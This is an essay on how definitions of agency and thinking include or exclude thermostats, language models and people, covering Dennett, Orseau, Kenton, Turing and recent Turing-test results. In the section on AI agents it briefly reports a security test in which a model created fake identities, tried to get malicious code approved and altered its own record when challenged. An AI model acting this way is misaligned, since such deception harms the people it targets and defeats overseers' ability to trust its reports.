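# Whether AI Systems Have Agency and Can Think: How Definitions Include or Exclude Machines and Humans

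## What is being asked, and how a definition can go wrong

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can think and whether they have agency, and chatbots have made these everyday questions. Agency is roughly the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Thinking is roughly the use of internal representations to reach conclusions, solve problems or plan. People who argue over these words often agree about what the machines do, and much of the argument is about what the words cover.

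Suppose Anna and Ben ask a chatbot to seat eight wedding guests at two tables. Two cousins are not on speaking terms, and an aunt has to be near the door. The chatbot prints a plan that puts the cousins side by side, then a line about that mistake, then a second plan that works. Anna says it thought the problem through. Ben says it didn't think at all and only produced text. They go over the transcript together and agree about every line, including the mistake and the repair, and about how such software works in general, but they still disagree about whether it thought.

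In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing from its front to its side to its back. Once the meaning is settled, there is nothing left to argue about. Anna and Ben may be in the same position, if by "thinking" she means solving a problem in steps and he means something that involves experience. But if Ben believes the chatbot copied its plan from a similar puzzle on the web and Anna doesn't, they disagree about a fact that somebody could investigate. Chalmers hopes that clarifying the words will either dissolve a disagreement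 or expose the real one underneath. He also grants that some verbal disputes matter a good deal, since what counts as "murder" changes what happens to people.

### Agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that, in a very broad sense, agency is virtually everywhere. Acid, for example, acts on metal. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, the capacity to act intentionally. The standard theory, which grew out of Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s, explains intentional action by its causes. An event is an intentional action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way and make sense of it from the agent's point of view. For example, you flip a switch because you want light and believe the switch will turn it on. If the light also alerts a burglar, you alerted him, but not intentionally. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like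 Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope. This desire unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, so it causes him to let go, but he does not do so intentionally.

On this theory, only things with mental states are agents, and most of its defenders take those to be real internal states with content. Other accounts require less. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a "minimal agency" that even bacteria have. A bacterium is a unified thing, distinct from its environment, and it regulates its exchanges with that environment to stay alive. This account doesn't require an agent to represent a goal, but it still excludes software because it requires a metabolism that maintains itself. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Barandiaran and Almendros have since applied conditions of this kind to current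 language models and concluded that they are not agents.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) summarises Patrick Butlin's account of agency, which has no biological condition. Butlin holds that a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help to reach a goal over several steps. Christian List's view is closer to the standard theory. He holds that an agent has states that encode how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. List thinks that firms, courts and states qualify.

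### Thinking

The rough definition above relies on internal states that "stand for" things, which philosophers call representations. Millière and Buckner give two conditions that theories of representation have converged on. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information in what it does next. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong. For example, flies, and occasionally bees, trigger a certain state in a frog's brain. If that state stood for whatever triggers it, it would stand for "fly or bee" and never be wrong. Most theories therefore add that evolution or learning gave the state a function, such as detecting flies, and that the state is wrong when something else triggers it.

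Not every move from one such state to another is thinking. Hearing "curiosity killed the" and adding "cat" is association. Applying the rule "if A then B; A; therefore B" is different, because the rule works the same way whatever A and B are about. On the functional accounts, a process is reasoning if it uses procedures of this general kind, though some accounts are looser and include flexible problem-solving by animals without logic or language. Paul Boghossian's much stricter account requires the reasoner to take her premises to justify her conclusion. Many philosophers reject views like his for excluding unconscious reasoning in people and most reasoning in animals.

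Thinking can also mean conscious thought, which the thinker experiences. Suppose a mathematician goes to bed stuck on a proof and wakes up with it. She may have done some thinking in her sleep if thinking is problem-solving with representations, but she did none until she woke if thinking has to be conscious. I doubt that ordinary English settles which definition is right.

Consciousness is distinct from agency and thought. A system is conscious, in the sense philosophers debate, if there is something it is like to be that system. Millière and Buckner note that a system could have some limited agency without being conscious. Similarly, in *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) think we can understand knowledge, belief and desire in undemanding terms, but that conscious experience calls for much more caution. Intelligence concerns how well a system solves problems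 and over what range. It differs from thinking, since a pupil who gets a multiplication wrong has still thought. Moral status concerns whether harm to a being matters for that being's own sake, and a newborn has it before she can plan anything.

### Too narrow and too broad

A necessary condition is one that a thing can't do without, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of an elephant called Nellie. If Nellie is an elephant, she has a trunk, so being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. A full definition gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. For example, Cockneys are by tradition all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells.

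Suppose someone defines thinking as having some feature C. This implies that C is necessary for thinking (everything that thinks has C) and sufficient for it (everything that has C thinks). If even one person thinks without C, then C is not necessary and the definition is too narrow. The definition is too broad if even one trivial device has C, because C is then not sufficient.

Using language is neither necessary for thinking nor sufficient for it, at least if any use of language counts. A toddler who cannot yet talk but wants a biscuit, looks up at the counter, fetches a stool and climbs has solved a problem without language, though Davidson argued that having beliefs and desires requires linguistic competence. A talking lift announces the third floor in good English when it gets there, and nobody supposes that it thinks. The lift is not a counterexample to Descartes's stricter version,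 which requires fitting answers to whatever anyone says. He held that even the dullest person can give such answers and that no machine could. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed an open-ended conversation test of this kind to replace the question of whether machines can think.

A defender of the definition might reply that the lift only plays a recording and doesn't *use* language. That's fair, but the defender then has to say what using language is. If it is meaning something by one's words, the definition explains thinking by something that already seems to include thinking.

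"Responds to its surroundings" also fails as a definition of thinking. An automatic door meets it, while a man lying still in a dark room, working out a sum in his head, may respond to nothing around him for ten minutes and think throughout. Requiring only the *capacity* to respond would include the man, since he would presumably jump if someone shouted, but it would still include the door. There are also harder human cases than his, because the definition has to fit everyone who thinks, not only healthy adults. The phrase works slightly better as a definition of agency. It is hard to think of an agent with no capacity to respond to anything, so that capacity may well be necessary for agency, but the door still shows that it isn't sufficient.

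Combining conditions is the obvious repair, but it can fix one kind of error while leaving another. Joining them with "and" can only shrink the class of things that qualify. "Uses language and responds to its surroundings" excludes the door, but it still excludes the toddler and includes the lift, which speaks and responds to its buttons. Joining the conditions with "or" can only enlarge the class, which brings back both the toddler and the door.

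Showing that C is not necessary or not sufficient for thinking does not settle whether a chatbot thinks. If C is not necessary, the chatbot's lack of C does not show that it doesn't think, and if C is not sufficient, its having C does not show that it does.

### What a definition is for

How much a counterexample weakens a definition depends on the definition's purpose. Some definitions report how people ordinarily use a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls these "descriptive", and they are open to objection if they don't match the way people talk. If competent speakers say that a chess program "is thinking" while its clock runs, a lexicographer has to record that use, whether or not philosophers accept it.

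A chemist who wants to know what gold is studies the metal, not the word. Definitions that aim at the nature of a thing can overturn ordinary judgements. Slow Boring's *Nobody knows what they're talking about on A.I. consciousness* gives the example of ducks, which modern biologists count as dinosaurs because they define dinosaurs by descent, though most people would laugh at the idea. Someone who studies the nature of thinking in the same way might conclude that everyone had misclassified a few cases. Such revisions have limits, because a chemist whose theory left out every gold ring would no longer be describing gold, and the same newsletter quotes B. F. Skinner's remark that "the mystery which surrounds a thinking machine already surrounds a thinking man." A definition can also fail because of a possible counterexample, even if no actual one exists, which is why philosophers consider machines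 that nobody could build.

A definition can also set a term's meaning for a particular purpose. Rudolf Carnap called one version of this "explication", in which one keeps the central uses of a word and decides the rest by stipulation. A bank's security team might define an agent as any program that can move money without a person approving each payment. That definition includes a standing order for the rent, which does no harm if the team only wants a list of programs to check. Fourie's own proposal is somewhat similar, since it separates legal from moral agency so that lawyers can consider treating an AI system as a legal agent without presupposing that it is a moral one.

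People get confused when they treat a definition made for one purpose as if it served another. Engineers can call a product a "reasoning model" because of how they trained it, and readers can then take the label for a discovery about the product's nature. Anna could likewise stipulate a meaning of "thought" that makes her conclusion true, but that would not refute Ben's view.

### Language models and AI agents

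A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, its weights. The network takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a probability for each possible next token. In Millière and Buckner's example, "be" should have the highest probability after "To be or not to". The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network on the longer sequence, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

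In the network, each token starts as a generic list of numbers. Each layer revises that list based on the other tokens, using a mechanism called attention. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can make the numbers for "it" reflect "class".

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, engineers run the network over an enormous body of text and code, often trillions of words, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error in predicting the next token. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, engineers adjust the weights further by training the model on sample conversations, and then on human rankings of its replies, so that it tends to give the kind of reply people prefer. The most advanced models go through another stage, which teaches them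 to write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer. This improves their results on reasoning problems, but the text is not a reliable guide to how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of such text can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right, so Anna should be careful about how much she relies on the line about the cousins. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and a chatbot keeps track of a conversation because the software feeds the earlier text back in.

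In the AI industry, an agent is a language model that developers run in a loop with tools and some form of memory. The model's output may include a request to search the web or run code. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, perhaps hundreds of times, until the task is finished or something stops it.

The name does not settle whether such a system has agency. Millière and Buckner think many of these systems arguably meet Butlin's standard. They also report Leonard Dung's view that agency has several dimensions, and that language models score low on autonomy, because they wait for a prompt, and on efficacy, because they have no direct physical effect on the world. The point about efficacy already looks dated, because a model can act on people and software without a body. Fourie describes a security test of Anthropic's model Mythos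 5 that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed. The model looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, tried to get one maintainer to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The point about autonomy holds up better, because the model was pursuing a goal it had been given.

### Inflationism and deflationism

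Grzankowski and colleagues use *inflationism* for the view that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are correct, and *deflationism* for the view that none are. A deflationist has to rule out every such attribution, while an inflationist needs only one to be correct, such as that a chatbot knows the capital of France, and need not claim that the chatbot feels anything. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that in practice few people hold either view about mental states in general, and that people argue instead about a particular capacity, such as understanding what words mean.

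Their own position is a modest inflationism. The everyday habit of crediting chatbots with beliefs and desires gives some reason to think that they have them, though further evidence can defeat that reason. A committed deflationist will answer that the habit is very weak evidence, since people also talk this way to cars. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that everyone who credits language models with minds could be mistaken, but they think we can presume, absent contrary evidence, that a coherent and knowledgeable conversation partner has a mind, which we can't presume of a rock or a puddle. Ben doesn't have to take a side yet. If he denies only that the chatbot had conscious thoughts about the cousins, he can still allow that it knew they were not on speaking terms, which would make him an inflationist.

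## The thermostat: definitions of agency that let in simple devices

The definition of agency as "responds to its surroundings" is too broad, because an automatic door would then count as an agent. Several definitions that computer scientists use are nearly as broad. The usual test case is the thermostat, a thermometer joined to a switch that turns the heating on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer.

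### Textbook agents

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A thermostat has both, so it is an agent by this definition. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) describes the textbook's five kinds of agent: simple reflex, model-based reflex, goal-based, utility-based and learning agents. A thermostat is a simple reflex agent because it applies fixed rules to whatever it currently senses. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps a record of where it has been is a model-based reflex agent. A goal-based robot taxi compares routes until it finds one that arrives on time, while a utility-based taxi also scores the routes for cost and comfort and takes the best.

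Russell and Norvig made the definition broad on purpose. They offer it as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. An engineer can use it to describe a thermostat and a robot taxi in the same terms and ask how well each does its job. Like the bank's definition of an agent, theirs suits its purpose but doesn't settle whether a chatbot has agency.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, ascribed three possible beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot, or fine. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He granted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but he chose it because such a simple case makes clear what ascribing a belief involves.

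Yoav Shoham's *Agent-Oriented Programming* (1993) gives a similar example, a light switch. We can coherently treat the switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and flicking it as our way of telling it what we want. This description fits everything the switch ever does, but Shoham argued that it gains us nothing because we already have a simpler mechanical account. So a description in terms of beliefs has to be useful as well as fit the system's behaviour.

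Stan Franklin and Art Graesser tried to separate agents from ordinary software in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996). They pointed out that Russell and Norvig's definition makes every program an agent if anything that supplies input counts as an environment. On their own definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and so as to affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because the payments it makes don't normally change the input it reads next. A spell checker that runs when you press a button also fails, though one that corrects as you type might pass. A thermostat passes because the heating it turns on changes the temperature it measures next, and Franklin and Graesser accepted it as an agent of the lowest kind. The words "its own agenda" could exclude the thermostat if the householder's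 setting isn't the thermostat's own goal.

Adlam and colleagues exclude simple devices by starting from the most demanding kind of agent on the textbook's scale. They require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. Suppose you could walk to work or take the bus, and there is a 0.8 chance of rain. Exercise has a value of 5 to you and getting wet has a value of −10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. Its expected value is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and you take the bus if its expected value is higher. The thermostat never compares two options, so it is not an agent. A person who grabs a falling cup without weighing her options is still an agent, because the conditions concern what she is able to do. A bacterium that swims towards sugar presumably isn't an agent, which will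 bother people who tie agency to living things. Adlam and colleagues claim that their concept captures the kind of agency people exercise when they deliberate, not that it is the only correct one.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett developed the idea of usefulness into a theory of what it is to have beliefs. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, which he called stances. You take the physical stance towards a chess computer when you predict its next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. You take the design stance when you assume that it works as its designers intended and predict the move from its program. You take the intentional stance when you treat it as a rational player that knows the rules and wants to win, and predict that it will make the best move it can find. Only the intentional stance is practical for someone playing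 against the computer.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range. One worry is that anyone can take this stance towards anything. Dennett's own example is a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but we already knew that it would, so the beliefs add nothing to a physical description. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make a similar point about a falling stone. If the stone "wants to reach the ground", we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly.

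The stance adds a great deal when we apply it to people. If a friend says she will meet you at the station at noon, you can predict roughly where she will be hours from now without knowing anything about her muscles or whether she will walk, take a taxi or catch a bus. A physicist who predicted each of her movements separately would miss what these routes have in common.

The thermostat comes in between. "It wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder" predicts that the heating will come on, but so does "it switches on below 20 degrees", which is just as short. It is also unclear that the supposed beliefs are about temperature, because, as Dennett noted, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if it were attached to other inputs and outputs. He thought that the more ways a device has of sensing and affecting the world, the fewer interpretations of its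 internal states will fit. If a heating system could also see frost on the window, read a weather forecast and order more oil, its states would be much harder to interpret as being about a water tank. Dennett saw no single point at which such additions turn a thermostat into something that really represents its world. He therefore accepted the plain thermostat as the limiting case, the simplest artefact for which the stance works.

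This makes the verdict seem to depend on who is predicting. A being that could calculate the path of every particle would not need the intentional stance to predict people either. Dennett replied that such a being would still miss a real pattern. This is a good reply for people, whose behaviour has so much pattern to find, but it helps less with the thermostat, where descriptions with and without beliefs and desires are about the same length and capture the same small pattern.

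### Comparing an agent model with a device model

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of descriptions into a calculation. A "device", in their terms, is something one describes by what it does in response to each input. An "agent" is something one describes by a goal, together with the assumption that it usually takes the best step towards that goal. An observer records what a system does and works out how probable this behaviour would be if the system were a device, averaged over many possible devices, and how probable it would be if the system were an agent, averaged over many possible goals. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

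P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent model had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device model included every table that sets the next move based on the last move and the contents of the square ahead. Each table has 24 entries, one for each combination of four last moves and six kinds of square, and there are about 280 trillion possible tables. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device was about one in a thousand. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach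 using any simple table of reactions.

The method excludes some behaviour that looks purposeful. One triangle followed the walls, and the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explained its path far better than any of the four goals did, though an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid the walls. The thermostat remains a borderline case, on what Orseau and colleagues call a knife edge, because its descriptions as a device and as an agent are about equally simple. They also discuss AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that plays the board game Go well without searching ahead. It only reacts to the position on the board, but describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words, so a system can count as an agent without planning.

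The verdicts depend on which agents and devices the observer considers. In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent model that assumed a single unchanging goal did worse than the device model, but one that allowed occasional changes of goal did much better. Choosing the devices raises a deeper difficulty. Suppose the observer considers every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. Every agent then also counts as a device, because "work out the best route to the balloon and take the next step" is itself a program. Describing an agent as a device adds only the length of the planning routine, so the agent explanation can never beat the device explanation by more than that fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time. But the agent model isn't penalised for planning,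 so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate. How many systems count as agents therefore depends partly on the choice of penalties. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

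### What happens when the heater cools

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this method. First, if a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already so short that no goal could shorten it. Second, the method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, so the method might class it as an agent, even though the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider.

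Under their own definition, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, unlike the rock, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

The formal version uses causal experiments, which Kenton and colleagues illustrate with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse will start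 going left once it has found this out, perhaps over repeated trials. It would also change sides if the ice got so bad that it usually slid the wrong way.

Kenton and colleagues separate the variables (the mouse's choice, its position, whether it gets the cheese) from the mechanisms that determine them. The mouse's policy is the mechanism behind its choice. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the policy changes. The choice counts as a decision if the policy responds to a change in how some later variable works, but stops responding when the experimenter cuts the choice off from all its effects. The second condition rules out a mouse that goes left only because the noise of moving the cheese startles it, since that mouse would go left even if doing so achieved nothing.

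The same experiments show that the cheese is the mouse's goal, because the mouse responds to where the cheese is even though getting it leads to nothing further in the model. The mouse stops responding to the ice once its own position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position matters only as a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents must always choose the best policy, and the experimenter must be able to change every mechanism in a way that the agents can take into account.

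Under this definition, the thermostat is not an agent, because it keeps following the same rule even when the rule does the opposite of what it was for. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 18 still switches the heater on, and the room gets colder. The temperature is still below the setting, so the thermostat leaves the heater on and the room keeps getting colder.

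But if its designers had known about such a heater, they would have built the thermostat to switch on when the room is too warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system by rewarding it for success. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, so the whole training system counts as an agent. The trained policy generally does not, because its weights are frozen and it would keep doing what used to work. They admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think it shows that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

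That is plausible for the thermostat, whose designers are people. But this larger "agent" may not be what people are asking about. Someone who wonders whether her thermostat is an agent doesn't mean to include the engineers who designed it.

The definition also includes devices only slightly more complex than an ordinary thermostat. An engineer could add a few lines of code that check whether the temperature moves towards the setting after the heater comes on, and reverse the rule if it moves away. Connected to the altered heater, this thermostat would make one mistake and then correct itself. It changes its policy when its actions have different effects, and would stop changing its policy if it could find no link between the switch and the temperature. A defender of the definition can accept the device as a minimal agent, or exclude it by requiring a system to adapt to many kinds of change.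 The second option requires someone to specify how many kinds are enough.

### Language models and people with fixed habits

A language model's weights normally stay fixed in use, so it seems to fail for the same reason as a frozen policy. But it can adapt within a conversation. Suppose a model is tidying a shared folder with a command called "archive", and someone changes the software so that "archive" deletes files. If the model reads about the change in a message, or its input shows that a file has disappeared, it may well stop using the command until it has copied the files somewhere safe. Does that count as a change in its policy?

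If the policy is the complete rule that maps the input to the next token, it hasn't changed, because the same weights produced "archive" before the warning and the copying after it. But Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn from earlier trials and then look at what it does in later ones. If we treat the conversation as a series of trials in the same way, the policy for later trials has changed. *Discovering Agents* doesn't discuss this case, but it counts people as agents because they would usually adapt if suitably informed, and it notes that we can inform them in ordinary language. We can inform a language model in the same way, which favours treating the two alike. Requiring the change to outlast the conversation would be too strict, since someone who can't form new memories may still choose another route when you tell her that the bridge is closed.

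This doesn't yet make the model an agent, because its behaviour also has to depend on consequences. Perhaps the word "deletes" makes cautious text more likely, whatever the model's actions would achieve. An experimenter could tell the model that it is working on a disposable copy of the files. If it is just as careful, that is some evidence that its caution didn't depend on what would happen to the files, although the model might reasonably distrust the message. A model could also pass this test with files and fail it in an environment unlike anything in its training.

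People with fixed habits raise a similar question. If an electrician moves a light switch that a man has used every evening for twenty years, the man may keep reaching for the old spot for a week, even though he knows where the switch is now. During that week his reaching fails the test, but he is still an agent because he will adapt in time, and would adapt at once if touching the wall gave him a shock. If he could never adapt in this one respect, we would say that he had lost control of this movement but was still an agent. The definition applies most naturally to particular behaviours, and a person has many of them.

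Compulsions are harder to classify. Suppose a woman washes her hands forty times a day. She knows that this doesn't protect her from infection, and she would go on washing even if it made infection more likely, so her washing doesn't adapt to its effect on infection. But she may wash because it relieves her anxiety, and if it stopped doing that, she might well do something else. Whether the washing counts as a decision therefore depends on whether the causal model includes her anxiety. Kenton and colleagues concede that which variables their method labels as decisions or goals depends on which variables the modeller has included.

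### Two proposals for a lower bound

Two recent papers propose conditions that a system must meet to be an agent at all. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look inside the system because they think behaviour is a misleading guide. The best poker player may lose through bad luck, and two systems that behave alike may work in quite different ways. They distinguish three classes of system:

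- A Class I system has no memory and reacts directly to its input.
- A Class II system has an internal state, so its response also depends on past inputs, but the rule that combines them never changes.
- A Class III system changes the rule itself as a result of its own earlier activity.

They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't sufficient for agency.

Some of their examples are memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to them. An ideal memristor has a memory but obeys a fixed law, so it belongs to Class II. Kagan and colleagues also simulate one with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity in response to its own recent activity. When they drive both with a regular signal, the ideal memristor settles into a repeating cycle, while the modified one's cycle drifts. The drift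 shows that its rule is changing, which puts it in Class III, though they don't call it an agent.

The proposal excludes decision trees, simple reflexes and thermostats, even thermostats that adjust their thresholds. It may also exclude some human responses. People with one type of blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and no awareness of what they see, but they can still react to it. Kagan and colleagues suggest that these reactions may be only Class II and may not be actions of an agent, though these people are clearly capable of Class III processing.

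However, the thermostat fits the scheme badly. In a Class I system, you should be able to recover the input from the output, apart from noise, but "the heating is on" doesn't tell you whether the room is at 5 degrees or 15. In the paper's simulation of a thermostat, a timing signal switches the device between two settings regardless of the input, which is not how a thermostat works. The paper also lists "Bang Bang" thermostats, which are also either fully on or fully off, under Class II. The thermostat doesn't reach Class III under either classification, but the reason should be clearer.

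The border between Class II and Class III is more important for AI. Kagan and colleagues give no verdict on language models. A model with fixed weights and a growing conversation looks like Class II, since the conversation works as a changing state and the weights as a fixed rule. But they put recurrent neural networks in Class III, and in ordinary use these can also have fixed weights and a changing state. One can also redescribe any Class III system as Class II by counting its current rule as part of its state, which leaves a fixed procedure for updating a larger state. To prevent this, the proposal needs a principled way to distinguish a system's rule from its state.

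*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) sets a different minimum. It requires an agent to have perception, intent, constraints on what it may do, feedback, and affective-conative inference, which means weighing what matters in the present situation, and why, in light of the system's commitments. A system that entirely lacks any of the five is not an agent, however capable it is. Ferreira imagines a personal assistant that receives a warning from an important system at work, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The assistant puts the warning first, but the messages should have come first if they had said that one of the children was injured. The signals alone don't determine the order, so the assistant has to judge which matters most.

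A thermostat has a sensor and feedback, and perhaps a kind of intent in its setting, but it fails Ferreira's minimum for agency because it doesn't weigh one target against another. Ferreira argues that feedback explains how a system pursues a target once the target is active, but not how one of several possible targets comes to matter. A machine that only plays Go might also fail, however well it plays, if it never has to consider whether anything else matters. Waiting for a prompt doesn't disqualify a chatbot, since Ferreira allows that a system that acts only when told can meet the minimum.

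The problem is that each element only has to be present "at least in part". Many heating controllers have an energy-saving mode that they override when the pipes might freeze, so they rank one consideration above another according to the situation. If that counts as partial appraisal, a thermostat with one extra rule meets the definition. If it doesn't, appraisal has to mean something more, and a definition of agency that depends on things mattering to a system needs an account of what mattering is. Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical.

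### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think that no definition will settle such cases by itself. Their conditions for agency are much like those of Barandiaran and colleagues' minimal agency, but don't include metabolism. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each of these conditions first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

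The boundary of a person holding a stick may include the stick or leave it out, depending on what she is doing with it. Kenton and colleagues found that whether something is the source of its own action depends on which variables the causal model contains. Goals are too easy to find. A broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, a goal that assigns zero reward to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. An observer therefore needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of usefulness, to pick out the meaningful goals. Finally, a fixed policy that takes different actions in different situations is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if one looks at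 the rule as a whole, which always gives the same action for the same input. The same ambiguity arose for the language model in the shared folder.

Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. But a property can be relative and still be a matter of fact. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track. Similarly, once we have said which changes in the heater to consider and whether to include the designers, anyone can find out whether the thermostat adapts. The comparison is limited because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and Abel and colleagues offer nothing like that for agency. They acknowledge that they have not formally defined a reference frame or proved their claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

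Their claim rules out saying that thermostats are or aren't agents without specifying what counts as a goal or as adapting. It does not exclude any device from agency. This doesn't make all frames equally good. A frame in which the broken thermostat has a goal and a woman planning her route to work has none would be useless for predicting either of them. It is much easier to find reasonable frames that differ on whether a thermostat or a language model is an agent than reasonable frames that differ on whether she is.

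## The lookup table: judging thought by conversation alone

Abel and colleagues want us to choose a frame of reference before we ask whether something is an agent. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think. He argued that if we defined "think" by how people normally use the word, we would have to settle the question with something like a Gallup poll, which is absurd. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and asked instead how well a machine could do in a game.

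### The imitation game

In Turing's game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out from their typed answers which is which. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to mislead. If asked about his hair, he might say it is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In the version that became standard, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person, and both try to seem human.

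Typing hides the players' voices and looks. Turing thought these were as irrelevant to the machine's abilities as losing a race against an aeroplane is to a man's. The interrogator can ask about anything. In Turing's sample questions, a witness declines to write a sonnet, then takes half a minute to add 34,957 to 70,764. The witness answers 105,621, which is 100 too low, an error a person might make.

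Turing saw that a machine might lose the game because it thought in a way very different from ours. He called this objection very strong, but said that it needn't trouble us if a machine could play well. So he never made winning a necessary condition for thinking. Rapaport (2026) stresses in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing was replacing the question about thinking, not defining the word. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, so the machine would win at least 30% of the time.

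### Real people who lose the game

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party game with students from the University of California San Diego and paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The 284 participants took turns as interrogator and human witness, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. Jones and Bergen later published the full design and a longer follow-up in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

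The machines were three language models (GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The basic prompt told the models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human, and it included some background, such as recent news. The "persona" conditions added an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

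| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
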